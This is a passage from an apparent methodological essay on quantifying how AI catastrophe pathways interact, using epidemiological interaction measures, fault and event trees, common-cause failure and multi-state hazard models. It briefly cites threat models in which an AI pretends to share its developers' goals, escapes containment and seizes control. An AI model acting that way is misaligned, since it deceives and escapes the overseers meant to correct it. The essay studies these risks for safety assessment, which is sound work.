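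The choice of scale can change the sign of the interaction. Suppose the risk is 1% with neither failure, 2% with A, 3% with B and 5% with both. Adding the separate increases in risk predicts 4% for the pair, while multiplying the risk ratios predicts 6%. Both models fit the four risks perfectly, but b₃ is positive (one percentage point) and β₃ is negative (−0.17). Readers therefore learn very little from a reported "positive interaction" unless the scale is named.

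### Ratios and the relative excess risk

Epidemiologists often work with relative risks. The relative risk of a combination, written RR, is its risk divided by the risk with neither factor. There is positive multiplicative interaction if RR₁₁ is greater than RR₁₀ × RR₀₁, and positive additive interaction if the contrast is greater than zero. The relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI) expresses the contrast in ratios:

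$$\text{RERI} = RR_{11} - RR_{10} - RR_{01} + 1 = \frac{\text{interaction contrast}}{p_{00}}$$

RERI is useful when a study can estimate ratios but not absolute risks. This is common in case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who don't. Basten and colleagues point out that multiplying RERI by the background risk gives the absolute risk due to interaction.

If two factors each raise the risk, multiplying their relative risks always gives a higher joint risk than adding their excess risks. The difference, in relative risks, is (RR₁₀ − 1)(RR₀₁ − 1). Two factors whose relative risks multiply are therefore superadditive, even though a logarithmic model of the risk needs no product term for them.

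RERI doesn't work properly with protective factors. Katsoulis and colleagues imagine two drugs that each cut the risk of heart disease by 75%. Adding their effects gives a relative risk of −0.5 for somebody who takes both, which is impossible. They therefore treat *not* taking each drug as the risk factor. An AI risk model should do the same with safeguards, using "no emergency response" as the factor instead of "emergency response".

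A more serious problem for AI is that all of these ratios divide by p₀₀. The running example sets p₀₀ to zero, so it has no relative risks at all. Raising p₀₀ slightly, and keeping the risk at 5% with one failure and 40% with both, gives these results:

| Risk with neither failure | RR, one failure | RR, both | RR₁₁ ÷ (RR₁₀ × RR₀₁) | RERI | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 400 | 0.16 | 301 | 0.301 |
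| 0.5% | 10 | 80 | 0.80 | 61 | 0.305 |
| 1% | 5 | 40 | 1.60 | 31 | 0.310 |

Raising the assumed risk of an AI catastrophe in a world without either failure from 0.1% to 1% hardly changes the interaction contrast. But it reduces the relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI) by a factor of ten and moves the multiplicative interaction from strongly negative to strongly positive. Nobody knows whether this baseline risk is 0.1% or 1%, so a claim about multiplicative interaction would depend on an unknown number.

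### Independent action as a baseline

Two unrelated causes are slightly sub-additive, as noted earlier, so their combined risk offers an alternative baseline to the sum. Under independent action, each failure has its own separate chance of causing the catastrophe, and humanity escapes only if neither does:

$$p_{\text{both}} = 1 - (1 - p_{10})(1 - p_{01})$$

This version assumes no background risk. If there is some, p₁₀ and p₀₁ both include it, and dividing (1 − p₁₀)(1 − p₀₁) by 1 − p₀₀ avoids counting it twice.

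With separate risks of 5%, independent action and addition predict almost the same risk, so an assessor can compare the actual 40% with either. The two predictions differ by p₁₀ × p₀₁, which matters more when the separate risks are large. If each failure alone carried a 60% risk, addition would predict an impossible 120% and independent action would predict 84%. If the true risk with both were 90%, the contrast would be −0.3, but the risk would still be 6 points higher than independent action predicts. Somebody looking for a mechanism, such as one failure disabling the defence against the other, should compare the 90% with the 84%.

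### Asbestos and smoking

The classic data on two interacting causes come from Hammond and colleagues' 1979 study of American insulation workers, 276 of whom died of lung cancer. *Age Standardized Lung Cancer Death Rates for Cigarette Smoking and/or Occupational Exposure*, a teaching page from Virginia Commonwealth University, gives the four age-adjusted death rates. A man-year is one man followed for one year.

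| Group | Deaths per 100,000 man-years | Ratio to the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Neither exposure | 11 | 1.0 |
| Asbestos only | 58 | 5.2 |
| Smoking only | 123 | 10.9 |
| Both | 602 | 53.2 |

If the effects of the two exposures added, men with both would die at a rate of 58 + 123 − 11 = 170 per 100,000 man-years. The actual rate is 602, so the interaction contrast is 432. From the ratios, RERI is 53.2 − 5.2 − 10.9 + 1 = 38.1. (Dividing 432 by 11 gives 39 because of rounding.) RERI divided by RR₁₁, which *Identification of an additive interaction using parameter regularization and model selection* calls the attributable proportion, is 72%. Almost three quarters of the lung cancer deaths among smoking asbestos workers are therefore due to the combination, and removing either exposure would prevent them.

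Multiplication predicts a ratio of 5.2 × 10.9 = 56.7, slightly more than the observed 53.2. The index of multiplicative interaction is 0.94, so the same data show a large interaction on the additive scale and almost none on the multiplicative scale.

The men without asbestos exposure came from a separate American Cancer Society study, which covered a somewhat different period. If the true death rate among the non-smokers in that group had been 15 instead of 11, the contrast would have risen only from 432 to 436, but the multiplicative index would have risen to about 1.27.

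Most later studies find that the combination is worse than additive, but they differ on how much worse. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, a review that favours the multiplicative model, cites an analysis by Lee in which 30 of 31 datasets showed a more than additive effect, with no overall departure from the multiplicative model. *Exposure–Response Analyses of Asbestos and Lung Cancer Subtypes in a Pooled Analysis* reports the same pattern in men. But *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, which combines 17 studies, reports much smaller effects. In its cohort studies, which follow people over time, the relative risks were 2.72 for asbestos, 6.42 for smoking and 8.90 for both. An additive model predicts 8.14 for both and a multiplicative model predicts 17.5, so the combined risk was only slightly more than additive. The RERI is 0.76, compared with 38 in Hammond's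 data.

The terminology makes the disagreement harder to follow. *Absence of multiplicative interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking* describes two studies as showing neither additive nor multiplicative interaction. This can't be literally true of any population in which both exposures raise the risk, because addition and multiplication predict different joint risks. Presumably the studies couldn't tell the two patterns apart. It is still hard to say how strongly asbestos and smoking interact, even though they are about as well studied as any pair of causes and there are thousands of deaths to count.

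### A logistic score for AI risk

Sienicki and Sienicki propose a model of this kind for AI. For each pathway k, such as autonomous misalignment, they write a score

$$\rho_k = \sigma\Big(w_0 + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij} x_i x_j\Big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The x's are factors relevant to the pathway, which could include a system's autonomy, its access to outside tools and the weakness of the safeguards around it. Each w_ij is the coefficient on the product of one pair of factors, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1.

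They chose the logistic form partly because multiplying the factors would be too restrictive, since a single zero would make the whole risk score zero. For example, an AI system that takes one harmful action and then stops running has no persistence, so a product would score its risk as zero even though the damage may last. In the logistic form, the other factors can still keep the score up. However, the score never quite reaches zero, so a modeller who thinks an outcome is impossible under some conditions has to represent that separately.

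Sienicki and Sienicki warn that they have calibrated neither the coefficients nor the shape of the equation, and they provide no way to convert the scores into probabilities. A score of 0.5 means only that the terms inside the brackets add up to zero. The product terms cover only factors within one pathway, so even with perfect coefficients the equation wouldn't measure how much worse two pathways are together. To combine misalignment with misuse, organisational failure and competition, they use a separate function, Φ, which they leave unspecified because it would need compatible scores and some treatment of how the pathways overlap.

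They also caution that a positive w_ij need not produce a positive interaction in the output. This is easiest to see if we treat the output as a probability, purely for illustration.

In a logistic model with no product term (β₃ = 0), two failures together can still raise the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. If the baseline risk is 0.1% and each failure multiplies the odds by 10, the risk with one failure is about 1%. With both, the odds are 100 times the baseline odds and the risk is about 9%, nearly five times the additive prediction of about 1.9%.

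Now keep the failures exactly as they are and raise the baseline:

| Risk with neither failure | With one | With both | Additive prediction | Interaction contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.99% | 9.1% | 1.9% | +7.2 points |
| 9.1% | 50% | 90.9% | 90.9% | 0 |
| 50% | 90.9% | 99.0% | 131.8% | −32.8 points |

In the last row, one failure alone makes catastrophe very likely, so the other can add very little to the risk. A positive product term can't make the interaction positive. If it multiplied the joint odds by a further 10, the risk would rise to 99.9% and the contrast would still be −31.9 points. Even a risk of 100% would leave it at −31.8. In the first row, a negative product term would have to cut the joint odds more than fivefold before the interaction turned negative.

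Experts could therefore agree on how much each failure multiplies the odds and still disagree about whether the combination is worse than the sum. A crisis can add little risk to a loss of control that would almost certainly be fatal anyway, so experts who think a loss of control is usually survivable should worry much more about the added risk from the two happening together.

Odds ratios are also poor substitutes for relative risks once a catastrophe is no longer rare. In the first row, putting odds ratios into the RERI formula gives 100 − 10 − 10 + 1 = 81, which implies an interaction of 8.1 points instead of the true 7.2. Basten and colleagues accept the substitution only where the two ratios are close.

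### Three failures at once

Let C be a third failure, such as terrorists obtaining a dangerous AI model. The three-way interaction is

$$p_{111} - p_{110} - p_{101} - p_{011} + p_{100} + p_{010} + p_{001} - p_{000}$$

where the three digits show whether A, B and C are present. This is the contrast for A and B when C is present, minus the contrast for A and B when C is absent. It would be zero if C made no difference to how A and B interact.

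The Greek mortality data show that a third factor can change how two others interact. A poor diet and obesity had a RERI of −0.30 among women who didn't smoke and +1.11 among women who did. The estimates are imprecise, and the confidence interval for the second runs from −0.12 to 2.35, but Katsoulis and colleagues found the same reversal for the other two pairs. A study of diet and obesity that left out smokers would have given the wrong sign for the interaction among smokers.

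A model in which each failure multiplies the odds produces a three-way interaction in the risk, even without product terms. If C also multiplies the odds by 10 and the baseline is 0.1%, the risk with all three failures is about 50%. An assessor using the additive model might correctly measure the risk from each failure alone and from each pair, find a contrast of 7.2 points for every pair, and predict a risk of 24.4% for all three. The prediction is 25.6 points too low because the additive model has no three-way term.

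Logistic regression gets that example right only because the example was built from odds. Suppose instead that three safeguards protect against a catastrophe, any one of which can stop it, and each failure disables a different safeguard. The risk might be 1% with zero, one or two failures, and 40% with all three. All individual and pairwise coefficients are then zero on both the additive and the logistic scale. A model with no interaction terms beyond pairs, such as Sienicki and Sienicki's, would predict a risk of 1% for the triple failure. No amount of data on one or two failures could correct that prediction, and the number of combinations to examine doubles with each additional failure considered.

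### Counting prevented catastrophes

Policymakers want to know how many catastrophes an intervention would prevent, which requires the additive scale. The number prevented is the number of situations the intervention changes multiplied by the fall in risk in each, and a fall in risk is a difference, not a ratio. Basten and colleagues prefer the additive scale in public health for this reason. When resources are limited, it identifies the groups that would benefit most.

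In Hammond's data, smoking multiplied the lung cancer death rate by about 11 among men without asbestos exposure and by about 10 among asbestos workers. On the ratio scale, smoking looks slightly less important for the asbestos workers. But if smoking accounts for the whole difference in death rates, then without it there would be 544 fewer deaths per 100,000 man-years among the asbestos workers and only 112 fewer among the other men. A health service that could reach only one group should choose the asbestos workers.

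Ratios are still useful for building a model. If one failure makes a dangerous system three times as likely to escape and another makes an escape four times as likely to end in catastrophe, it is natural to multiply the baseline risk of catastrophe by 12, at least while the risks are small. But the modeller has to convert the result back into absolute risks before anyone uses it to set priorities.

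Suppose that the military crises in the running example cause the extra risk, and that a mediator can prevent 100 of them. If control of an AI system has already failed, preventing each crisis lowers the risk of catastrophe from 40% to 5%, so the mediator averts 35 catastrophes on average. If control hasn't failed, the risk falls from 5% to zero and the mediator averts 5. The difference of 30 is the interaction contrast multiplied by 100 crises. But the mediator removes 87.5% of the risk where control has failed and 100% where it hasn't, so a mediator who chose crises by percentage reduction would go where there are fewer catastrophes to prevent.

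## Event trees, fault trees and shared causes

A regression model gives a risk for each combination of failures, but it doesn't describe how the combination comes about. Nuclear and aerospace engineers draw the sequence of events as a tree and put a probability on each step. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of such trees to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975.

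### Event trees

An event tree starts with an initiating event, such as a burst cooling pipe, and works forward. It branches wherever events could go more than one way. For example, the emergency pumps start or they don't, and if they do, the operators leave them running or switch them off. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its branches, each conditional on everything that came before it on that path.

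In the version of the running example where the failures tend to coincide (J = 0.1), the event tree needs three sets of branches. The first is for whether a developer loses control of a system. The second is for whether a military crisis occurs, with a probability that depends on the first outcome. The third is for whether the catastrophe occurs, with a probability that depends on both earlier outcomes.

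| Control of the system | Military crisis | Chance of catastrophe | Probability of the whole path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost (20%) | Yes (50%) | 40% | 4.0% |
| Lost (20%) | No (50%) | 5% | 0.5% |
| Kept (80%) | Yes (12.5%) | 5% | 0.5% |
| Kept (80%) | No (87.5%) | 0% | 0% |

The total is 5%, as before. Copying the overall 20% onto both crisis branches would give the 3.2% for independent failures, and using 10% instead of 40% for the double failure would give the additive prediction of 2%. The crisis column represents dependence, and the catastrophe column represents interaction. A tree can handle both if each branch gets its own probability estimate.

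The order of the branches doesn't imply that the first failure causes the second. Starting with the crisis would give the same numbers with the headings swapped. The 50% figure would also be right whether losing control provokes crises or an arms race makes both failures more likely.

### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

A fault tree works backwards from a disaster, called the top event, to the events that could cause it. It connects them with OR gates, where any one input is enough, and AND gates, where all the inputs have to occur.

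In the version of the example where a military crisis disables the emergency response, the top event is a catastrophe that follows a loss of control. An AND gate joins three requirements: a developer loses control (20%), the system does something that would be catastrophic if nobody stopped it (40%), and the response fails. The third requirement has an OR gate below it, because the response can fail either when a crisis disables it or for some ordinary reason (one time in eight).

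A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. This tree has two, which both contain the loss of control and the dangerous action. The remaining event is the crisis in one and the ordinary failure of the response in the other. Engineers list the minimal cut sets to find a system's weak points, such as a set with only one event, which can cause the disaster by itself.

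Analysts usually calculate a fault tree's top-event probability by assuming that the basic events are independent. Here that gives a 30% chance that the response fails and a top-event probability of 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 2.4%. But if crises accompany half of all losses of control, the response fails in 56% of losses of control, and the top-event probability is 4.5%. Both calculations use the same gates and the same 20% chance of a crisis, so the error comes entirely from assuming independence.

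The interaction contrast depends on the gate. As in the earlier threshold example, it is +1 if the top event requires both failures (an AND gate) and −1 if either is enough (an OR gate).

### Common-cause failure

AND gates can make backup systems look more effective than they are. If two backup pumps each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, they fail together only 0.01% of the time. But the same flood can reach both pumps, and the same badly trained technician may have serviced them. Engineers call failures that share a cause in this way common-cause failures.

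The beta-factor model, which the nuclear engineer Karl Fleming proposed in the 1970s, is the simplest way to include it. Let Q be the probability that one safeguard fails, and let β be the share of its failures that come from a cause that also disables the other. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta Q + \big((1-\beta)\,Q\big)^2$$

With Q = 1% and β = 10%, the shared cause contributes 0.1%, and independent failures that happen to coincide contribute 0.9% squared, or about 0.008%. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times what it would be if all failures were independent, and almost all of it comes from the shared cause. In a fault tree, the shared cause is a cut set with one event.

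This changes which improvements are worth making. A third safeguard of the same kind would lower the risk only from 0.11% to 0.10%, because the shared cause would disable that one too. Halving β would lower it to 0.06%. The model is crude for more than two safeguards, since a real shared cause might disable two and leave the third working. Later versions add parameters for such cases. All versions need records of past failures to set their parameters.

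### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The Reactor Safety Study dealt with common causes in two ways. When its analysts could identify a shared component or power supply, they included it in the trees. For connections they couldn't trace, they calculated the joint probability of the failures under independence and under complete dependence, then took the geometric mean.

For two safeguards that each fail 1% of the time, the bounds are 0.01% and 1%, and the geometric mean is 0.1%, which is close to the beta-factor result above only by coincidence. If each safeguard failed once in 10,000 times, the same method would give a joint probability of one in a million, equivalent to assuming that only about 1% of failures have a shared cause. There is no reason why more reliable equipment should have a smaller share of common-cause failures.

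Critics objected that the geometric mean was arbitrary, and they could point to a recent accident. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama started a fire that burned through electrical cables and disabled several safety systems meant to back one another up. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis told the Commission in 1978 that it couldn't say whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had understated their uncertainty. It also concluded that nobody can prove that a set of trees is complete. The Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary in 1979, but the nuclear industry kept using the method.

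### Alignment techniques that fail together

AI developers now reason about safeguards in much the same way. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to defence in depth, which means using several protections so that one can fail without disaster. They compare a single alignment technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together one time in ten billion. If they fail in the same circumstances, they all fail together 10% of the time.

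Even a small beta factor can remove the benefit of combining techniques. If a tenth of each technique's failures come from a cause common to all ten, they fail together 1% of the time, which is no better than the single technique.

To see how much current techniques share, Dung and Mai checked seven of them against seven failure modes, by which they mean conditions where a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. Three of the techniques are cheap to add to the way companies already train models: feedback from human raters, feedback from another AI, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a weaker supervisor trains a more capable system. All three have these five failure modes:

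- very advanced capabilities or sudden jumps in capability
- systems that learn early in training to pretend they share their developers' goals
- emergent misalignment, where training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, produces bad behaviour in many other areas
- tasks where judging an answer is hardly easier than producing one
- systems that behave well in training but generalize from it in dangerous ways

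Other combinations look better, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which Dung and Mai think could expose a deceptive system. In representation engineering, developers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Representation engineering may not work on a system that is already deceptive, but it avoids several of debate's weaknesses. Dangerous generalization remains a problem for both, and for every other technique on the list except Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals.

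Two techniques can share a failure mode without failing together. One might fail against a mildly deceptive system and the other only against a very skilled deceiver, but a yes-or-no table would give both the same entry. The entries are also rough. Dung and Mai's table marks iterated amplification, in which a person breaks hard tasks into pieces for weaker AIs, as safe from deception and collusion, but in the text they accept that it may be prone to both. They call the analysis exploratory, and nobody could calculate a β from it.

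The remaining failure mode is unwillingness to spend money or give up performance for safety. It affects Scientist AI and iterated amplification. The paper recommends these two techniques because they have the fewest failure modes, but it predicts that private companies will avoid both for fear of falling behind. So in an AI race, developers would probably keep the techniques that are most likely to fail together. If the race also makes military crises more likely, it is a common cause of failures on two different routes.

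### Bayesian networks

An analyst can represent such a cause explicitly in a Bayesian network. Each node is a variable, with a probability for each state it can be in, and each edge is an arrow from one variable to another that it influences (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*). A node's parents are the nodes with arrows into it, and the analyst has to supply the node's probabilities for every combination of its parents' states.

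Suppose there is a 40% chance of an AI arms race. During a race, loss of control and a military crisis each have a 50% chance, independently, and without a race neither happens. Each failure then has a 20% chance overall, and the chance of both is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10%, as in the running example. Suppose instead that there is no race, and that losing control raises the chance of a crisis from 12.5% to 50%. This network has different arrows but produces the same event tree and the same total risk of 5%.

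The value of an intervention depends on which network is correct. If a new technique prevented every loss of control, the risk in the race network would fall to 1%, because crises would be as common as before. In the other network it would fall to 0.6%, because there would be fewer crises too. Preventing the arms race would eliminate the risk in the race network but have no effect in the other. An analyst couldn't determine which network is correct from the event tree above, or even from perfect records of how often the two failures coincide.

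A modeler can add the race to a tree, as an extra branch or as a basic event under both failures. But each extra yes-or-no branch can double the number of paths, and a network is easier to update. In the race network, learning that a race has begun raises the estimated risk of catastrophe from 5% to 12.5%, and learning that control has also failed raises it to 22.5%.

The race network needs nine probabilities: one for the race, two for each failure, and four for catastrophe. Listing every combination of the four variables would take 15, so leaving out unnecessary arrows saves work. This advantage disappears when a node has many parents. A node with ten yes-or-no parents needs 1,024 probabilities, and one with 20 needs more than a million.

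Modellers often reduce the number of probabilities with a shortcut called noisy-OR, which needs only one per parent. Noisy-OR is the same as the independent-action formula from the previous section, so using it to combine AI risks assumes that there is no interaction worth measuring. It would put the risk with both failures at 9.75% instead of 40%, and the total at about 2%.

Standard networks also can't contain loops, such as an arms race that provokes a war that speeds up the arms race. To represent a loop, a modeller has to copy the nodes for each successive period and give every copy its own probabilities. For pathways with feedback, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding unsafe interactions between the parts of a system and whatever controls them.

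### What AI risk models do about dependence

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents ASI-PATH, an early fault tree for AI catastrophe. It covers a single route, in which an AI improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence and seizes control. AND gates join six conditions, so blocking any one of them would prevent the catastrophe: such an AI is possible, somebody builds the initial version, containment fails, human attempts to make its goals safe fail, it doesn't make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it.

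Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they considered many of the parameters too uncertain, but they did draw some of the dependencies between conditions. Boards that review risky research could stop people from building the AI and could also insist on containment, so weak boards would make two of the six conditions more likely. Building the AI earlier may make its self-improvement slower and easier to contain, but it leaves less time to work out how to make the AI's goals safe. Multiplying six separately estimated probabilities would miss both effects.

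Barrett and Baum labelled two gates in their tree "AND/OR?" because it wasn't clear how the measures for making an AI's goals safe would combine. If any one measure is enough, catastrophe requires all of them to fail, and the failures are superadditive. If every measure is necessary, one failure does as much damage as all of them together, and the failures are subadditive. So the sign of the interaction depended on a question that was open in 2016, and Dung and Mai's exploratory analysis doesn't settle it.

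Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) cover a much wider range of hazards in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They argue that traditional fault trees can be insufficient for AI, because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates and because a system may fail in ways that nobody included in the tree. In their method, assessors instead trace pathways forward from a system's capabilities to harm in society, and backward from the harm. Assessors also account for "propagation operators", such as adversarial exploitation, which affect how a hazard develops into harm. An operator could in principle represent a military crisis that makes an escaped system more dangerous.

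The framework uses broad bands for likelihood and severity, for example one per order of magnitude, because there is too little data for exact probabilities. This is sensible, but it can hide interactions. The running example's totals of 2%, 3.2% and 5% would all fall in the same band, between 1% and 10%. The risk with one failure (5%) and the risk with both (40%) would fall in different bands, so an assessor looking for interactions should estimate the risk for each combination as well as the total.

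*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) builds a separate model for each of a small set of scenarios. For cyberattacks, combining the types of attacker, target and method gives 560 possibilities, from which the paper selects the most important. For each scenario, it estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success at each step and the damage from a successful attack.

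Murray and colleagues recognise that two capabilities can be dangerous together even when neither is worrying alone. But to keep their models simple, they avoid steps whose outcome would send an attack down a different path, because such steps introduce dependencies. A military crisis could easily be such a step, since it might change who attacks and who is free to respond. They also don't claim that the method works for diffuse risks that depend on cascading effects over time.

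In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume their parameters are independent, and that this is rarely justified. An AI that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping the malware avoid detection. Suppose an attack has five steps, and AI is equally likely to be weak or strong at this kind of work. Each step has a 20% chance of success if AI is weak and an 80% chance if it is strong. The average for each step is 50%, and multiplying the five averages gives a 3.1% chance that the attack succeeds. The correct figure is 16.4%, because the steps are either all easy or all hard.

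SaferAI's method avoids part of this problem. Murray and colleagues ask experts to estimate each step for an AI that can do benchmark tasks up to a stated difficulty, which holds one shared cause, the AI's capability, roughly fixed. Other shared causes remain, such as a victim whose defences are weak at every stage. Modelling them all would require many more estimates, since five parameters have ten pairs that might be correlated and ten have 45. Some of these estimates would be too uncertain to be worth including.

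The Bayesian-network proposal is better suited to representing dependence. Jackson and colleagues prefer networks to fault trees because a fault tree's fixed structure is hard to update as AI changes, and because a network can include defences as well as attacks. Their case study is phishing, so it doesn't link misuse to loss of control or military crises, although a network could. They expect the first networks to be small or medium-sized and to answer narrow questions. They also acknowledge that, in practice, networks often reduce every node to success or failure, which can leave out interaction effects.

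### Using several models together

The workshop participants leaned towards having many models instead of one. Whether an AI has crossed a risk threshold and which safeguard would help most are different questions, and a single model may be poorly suited to both. Several models of the same risk can also be compared, and the same intervention may come out best in all of them even if their estimates of the expected damage differ.

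In the workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues suggest averaging across models, as weather forecasters do, but leave open how to combine the outputs systematically and how to communicate the uncertainty when models disagree. Weather forecasters can give more weight to models that have predicted well, but there are no past AI catastrophes to score risk models against. Agreement between models is also less reassuring if they share a source of error. Teams that rely on the same benchmarks, or use the same language model in place of human experts, could all be wrong for the same reason, which would be a common-cause failure in the risk assessment itself.

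Models of *different* routes pose another problem, which averaging can't solve. If separate teams modelled loss of control and military crises in the running example, each could correctly report a 4.5% chance of a catastrophe involving its own failure. To calculate the true total of 5%, somebody has to know that both figures include the same 4% chance of a catastrophe involving both failures.

Jackson and colleagues raise the possibility of building models from shared components, which would require teams to agree on common definitions. If both teams used the same node for an arms race, somebody could join the two models there and calculate how often the failures coincide. The joined model would still lack the 40% risk when both failures occur, because neither team would have needed to estimate it for its own model.

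## Models in which one failure changes the rate of another

Event trees record whether failures happen, but usually not when or for how long. Suppose a developer loses control of an AI system in March and regains it in May, and a military crisis begins in September. A tree covering that year would count this as a double failure, although the two never overlapped. A multi-state model avoids this mistake by tracking which failures are present at each moment and how quickly one situation turns into another.

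### Five states and the rates between them

The running example has five states: no failure, loss of control only (A), military crisis only (B), both, and catastrophe. Each move between states has a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the move happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. At a constant rate h, the chance of the move within t years is 1 − e^(−ht). A rate of 2% a year gives each failure an 18.1% chance over ten years, close to the 20% used so far.

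Failure rates set how quickly the system moves from no failure to one failure and from one to both. Recovery rates set how quickly it moves back, such as when a developer regains control or two governments settle a dispute. Catastrophe rates set how quickly it enters the fifth state, which is absorbing, meaning the system cannot leave it.

Two failures can be dependent because one changes the rate at which the other starts. If crises start at a rate of 2% a year while developers control their systems and 10% a year after they lose control, losing control multiplies the crisis rate by five, a factor called the hazard multiplier. Failures interact when the catastrophe rate with both present is higher than the sum of the rates with each alone.

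The simplest version is a Markov model, in which the rates depend only on the current state. It implies that a crisis that began yesterday is as likely to end next month as one that has lasted three years, which is hard to believe. A semi-Markov model lets the rates depend on the time since the current state began. *Assessing and relaxing the Markov assumption in the illness-death model* (2021) calls this a clock-reset model. Some processes need more than one clock. *An Overview and Recent Developments in the Analysis of Multistate Processes* (Gorfine, Cook and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of chronic lung disease, where flare-ups may become more frequent and take longer to resolve the longer a patient has been ill. AI failures could follow the same pattern, or the opposite one if developers learn from each failure.

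### Two waits in a row

We assume for now that neither failure ever ends, and we ignore catastrophes. If A and B are independent, the probability that both occur within ten years is 0.181 × 0.181, or 3.3%.

If the first failure changes the other's rate, this multiplication no longer works, and the double failure has to be treated as two successive waits. The first wait ends when either failure occurs, so its rate, a, is the sum of the two failure rates, or 4% a year. The second wait is for the remaining failure, which now has rate r. If the first failure occurs at time s, the other has t − s years left in which to occur, so

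$$P(\text{both by } t) = \int_0^t a e^{-as}\left(1 - e^{-r(t-s)}\right)ds = 1 - \frac{r e^{-at} - a e^{-rt}}{r - a}$$

If r equals a, the probability is 1 − (1 + at)e^(−at) instead. If r is 2%, the probability is again 3.3%. If the first failure multiplies the other's rate by five, r is 10% and the probability is 12.8%. If the first failure prompts precautions that halve the other's rate, r is 1% and the probability is 1.7%.

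The formula assumes that r is the same whichever failure comes first. If losing control makes crises five times as frequent but crises don't affect the chance of losing control, the probability of both failures is about 8%. This is halfway between 3.3% (r = 1) and 12.8% (r = 5) because each failure is equally likely to come first.

A multiplier of five makes the double failure almost five times as likely over one year (0.19% instead of 0.04%), but the ratio falls over longer periods. Over ten years the double failure is 3.9 times as likely, and over fifty years, when both failures would often happen anyway, it is only about twice as likely (78% instead of 40%). An expert's hazard multiplier and her joint probability for the century can therefore look inconsistent when they aren't. The increase is also smaller if the effect is temporary. If the first failure multiplies the other's rate by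 five for only one year before it returns to 2%, the ten-year probability of both is 5.5%.

An assessor may not know whether the first failure would spread or prompt precautions. If it is equally likely to multiply the rate of the other failure by five or halve it, the probability of both failures is 7.3%, more than twice the 3.3% for independent failures. The two possibilities don't cancel, because precautions can lower the probability by at most 3.3 percentage points, while a harmful effect can raise it by many more.

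Suppose, as in the running example, that one failure lasting the whole ten years would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that both failures together would have a 40% chance over the same period. These figures correspond to catastrophe rates of about 0.5% and 5.1% a year.

| Effect of the first failure on the other's rate | Both failures within ten years, ignoring catastrophe | Catastrophe with one failure present | Catastrophe with both present | Total risk of catastrophe |
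|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves it | 1.7% | 0.86% | 0.26% | 1.12% |
| None | 3.3% | 0.83% | 0.51% | 1.34% |
| Multiplies it by five | 12.8% | 0.65% | 2.11% | 2.76% |

These totals are lower than the 3.2% and 5% in earlier sections, mainly because a failure that starts in the ninth year has only a year or so left to cause a catastrophe. The fivefold multiplier still doubles the total risk, and more than three quarters of the catastrophes now happen when both failures are present.

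Good medical evidence shows that multiplying separate risks can mislead. Pate, Sperrin and colleagues (2023), in *Developing prediction models to estimate the risk of two survival outcomes*, predicted the chance that older patients would develop both cardiovascular disease and type 2 diabetes within ten years. They built their models on the records of 100,000 people and tested them on another 100,000. Multiplying the separate risks often underestimated the joint risk, even after they adjusted for eight risk factors common to both diseases. A multi-state model did better, though it overestimated risk for the patients at highest risk. In simulations with 1,000 people, the multi-state model also performed poorly, because few people moved from one condition to both. Anyone estimating the equivalent rates for AI failures would have far fewer cases.

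### Recovery and the length of the overlap

Most failures end eventually, and a standard model in medical statistics, the illness–death model with recovery, allows for this. *The Challenge of Time‐to‐Event Analysis for Multiple Events* illustrates it with patients who go into hospital, come home and may go in again, and who may die at any point. The five-state model works the same way but tracks two conditions at once.

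Suppose that A and B are independent, each with a failure rate λ of 2% a year, and that people fix each failure at rate μ, so that it lasts 1/μ years on average. In the long run, each failure is present for a fraction λ/(λ + μ) of the time, and both are present together for

$$\left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\mu}\right)^2$$

The overlap depends only on the ratio of λ to μ, so ending failures twice as fast reduces it as much as halving how often they start. The table shows results for ten years that begin with no failures. The last column is an average over all possible decades, including the great majority with no overlap.

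| Average duration of a failure | Chance that A and B overlap | Average length of an overlap | Expected overlap in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ends | 3.3% | Until the ten years are up | 42 days |
| 5 years | 2.0% | Up to 2.5 years | 13 days |
| 1 year | 0.7% | About 6 months | 1.2 days |
| 1 month | 0.07% | About 2 weeks | 14 minutes |

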